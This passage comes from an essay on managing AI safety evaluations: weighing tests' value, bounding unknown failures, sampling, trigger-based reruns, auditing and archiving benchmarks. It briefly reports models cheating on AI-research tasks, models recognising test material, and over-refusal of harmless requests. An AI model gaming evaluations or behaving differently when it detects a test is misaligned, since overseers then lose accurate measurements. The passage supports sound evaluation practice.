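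Weighing tests one at a time can also mislead. *Retaining Repair Hypotheses for Cost-Aware Execution* (2026), a paper on choosing tests during software repair, shows that a test has no decision value if the same option is best after every possible result. According to the paper, though, several tests can be useful together even when none looks worth running alone. Duplicates can mislead too. Each of two identical tests has a low u because the other would catch the same fault. A developer that calculated both values before removing either test would drop both, so it has to recalculate u after every removal.

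The most serious omission is faults that nobody has imagined, since no one can assign a p to them. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses part of this problem. It starts from a classic method for estimating the chance that the next animal an observer meets belongs to a species not yet seen. If 20 kinds of failure each appear exactly once in 1,000 test sessions, the estimated chance that the next session shows a new kind is about 2%. The paper constructs an upper limit on this chance that stays valid however often the developer checks it, so testing can stop once the limit is low enough.

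They tried it on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, in which a language model had found 538 kinds of failure. Getting the limit below 10% took 3,045 sessions on average. A version that used automatic labels and checked only some of them needed 896 reliable labels, but 8,943 sessions.

A 10% chance of a new kind of failure is not very reassuring, and the method counts a trivial new failure the same as a catastrophic one. It also requires tasks that represent real use, or differ from it in a known way, and a grader that can recognise new kinds of failure. The method can help evaluators decide when to stop open-ended testing, but it doesn't give a value of p for a narrow test.

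It does suggest that broad tests deserve more credit than the rule gives them. A fixed set of questions about explosives is unlikely to reveal a new kind of misbehaviour, but even after a model had mastered nearly all of Anthropic's AI-research tasks, they revealed two forms of cheating not previously seen in them. A developer might reasonably set aside part of its budget for long agent tasks and samples of real conversations, without having to justify that spending by the individual faults they find.

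Regulators have to weigh the same things. In *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations*, Mougan, Morlock and colleagues (2026) start from the EU's legal principle of proportionality. A required evaluation must be informative enough to be suitable, it must be the least burdensome of the equally effective options, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. They call weighing information against burden an open challenge and expect it to need judgement as well as science. Developers seem to need both too. The rule is most useful for showing which guess a disagreement depends on.

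### Between keeping and deleting

A developer can usually find a compromise between running a test on every release and never running it again. The right compromise depends on why the test is in doubt.

| What is wrong with the test | Reasonable response |
|---|---|
| Models almost never fail it, but it could catch a regression | Run all of it, less often |
| It is informative but expensive | Run a sample |
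| It concerns one component or one kind of change | Run it after that changes |
| It is a capability test that models have mastered | Replace it and archive the old version |
| It is nearly redundant | Merge it with the other test, or archive it |
| Its grader or questions are faulty | Audit it, then repair or replace it |
| It is contaminated, or models recognise it | Replace it with new or more realistic material |
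| No decision depends on the threat it covers | Archive it, or delete it if the threat is gone for good |

**Running the test less often** makes sense when faults would otherwise go unnoticed for a long time. The table shows the average cost per release for the near-duplicate test if a missed fault persists from one release to the next and costs $10 million each time. The average includes testing, false alarms and the expected loss from faults that only this test would catch.

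| Policy | Users would notice after one release | Nobody would notice for ten releases |
|---|---|---|
| Test every release | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| Test every fourth release | $1,125 | $1,500 |
| Never test | $500 | $5,000 |

If users would quickly notice the fault a test checks for, dropping the test is the best option. If they wouldn't, running it occasionally is better than dropping it or running it every time. A developer can therefore retire tests of obvious faults, such as refusing harmless requests, more readily than tests of hidden ones.

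**Running a sample** works best when the score is well away from 0% and 100%, or when the developer only wants a ranking. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes a tool from the UK's AI Security Institute that stops testing once the estimate is precise enough. In nine trials, each with about 200 questions asked ten times, it would have saved 57% to 97% of the runs. Its scores differed from the full results by 0.6 percentage points on average.

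That difference is harmless for most purposes, but it is three times the failure rate of a model that fails 0.2% of refusal prompts. The tool has a safeguard against stopping too soon when the measured success rate is below 1%, because a rare success at a dangerous task matters, but it has no such safeguard near 100%. A refusal test scored by its share of safe answers would therefore get no protection, so developers should count unsafe answers as the "successes" instead. None of the nine trials had a score low enough to trigger the safeguard, which Pilditch tested separately.

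Ndzomga's method keeps only the tasks that between 30% and 70% of earlier agents solved. It cuts the number of tasks by 44–70% and preserves rankings well, but it predicts scores much less reliably when the agents' software changes. It is therefore a poor choice for checking a model against a limit, and it would discard every task that all models pass. Ndzomga recommends keeping full runs for when a benchmark is being set up, when evaluators are checking for drift, and when capability changes substantially. *EarlyEval* (2026) instead shortens individual runs by predicting from an agent's first steps whether it will succeed, and stopping when the prediction is certain enough.

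**Running a test after certain changes** requires a written list of the changes that trigger it. A new base model or a change in safety training should trigger nearly every test, while a filter update should trigger only the tests that involve the filter. The old jailbreaks that OpenAI reruns as regression tests would be natural ones to run after any change to how the model refuses.

The trigger can also be another test's result. Mougan and colleagues suggest starting with cheap tests that a dangerous model should pass easily, and running expensive ones only if the model does well. Their example starts with HonestCyberEval, which shows the model code containing a planted flaw. A model that fails even with this help is unlikely to manage a real attack. One that succeeds would go on to BountyBench and perhaps CyberGym, which are more realistic and cost more. This sequence works for models some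 way behind the frontier, but its last test was already too easy for the strongest ones, since Anthropic listed CyberGym as saturated the month the article appeared.

**Replacing the test** is the most expensive option, so it makes sense to check first whether the old one can be repaired. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* puts the cost of an automated audit of a 500-task benchmark at $200–400, often less than one run of the benchmark. Engineers still have to confirm and fix the problems the audit finds. The last round of repairs to SWE-bench Pro took about two hours per suspect task, or around $200 a task if an engineer's time costs $100 an hour.

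**Archiving it** makes sense for most tests that took a lot of work to build and are cheap to run. The Zero Energy hacking range is a good example. According to Faisal, it took five months to build, and its fastest run cost about $50. OpenAI's two newest models have mastered it, but a weaker model might still fail, and AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) says the institute expects to test other developers' frontier models. An archived test needs someone to maintain it. If nobody will, the developer can at least keep the questions, the grading instructions and the full transcripts, which would make the test much easier to rebuild.
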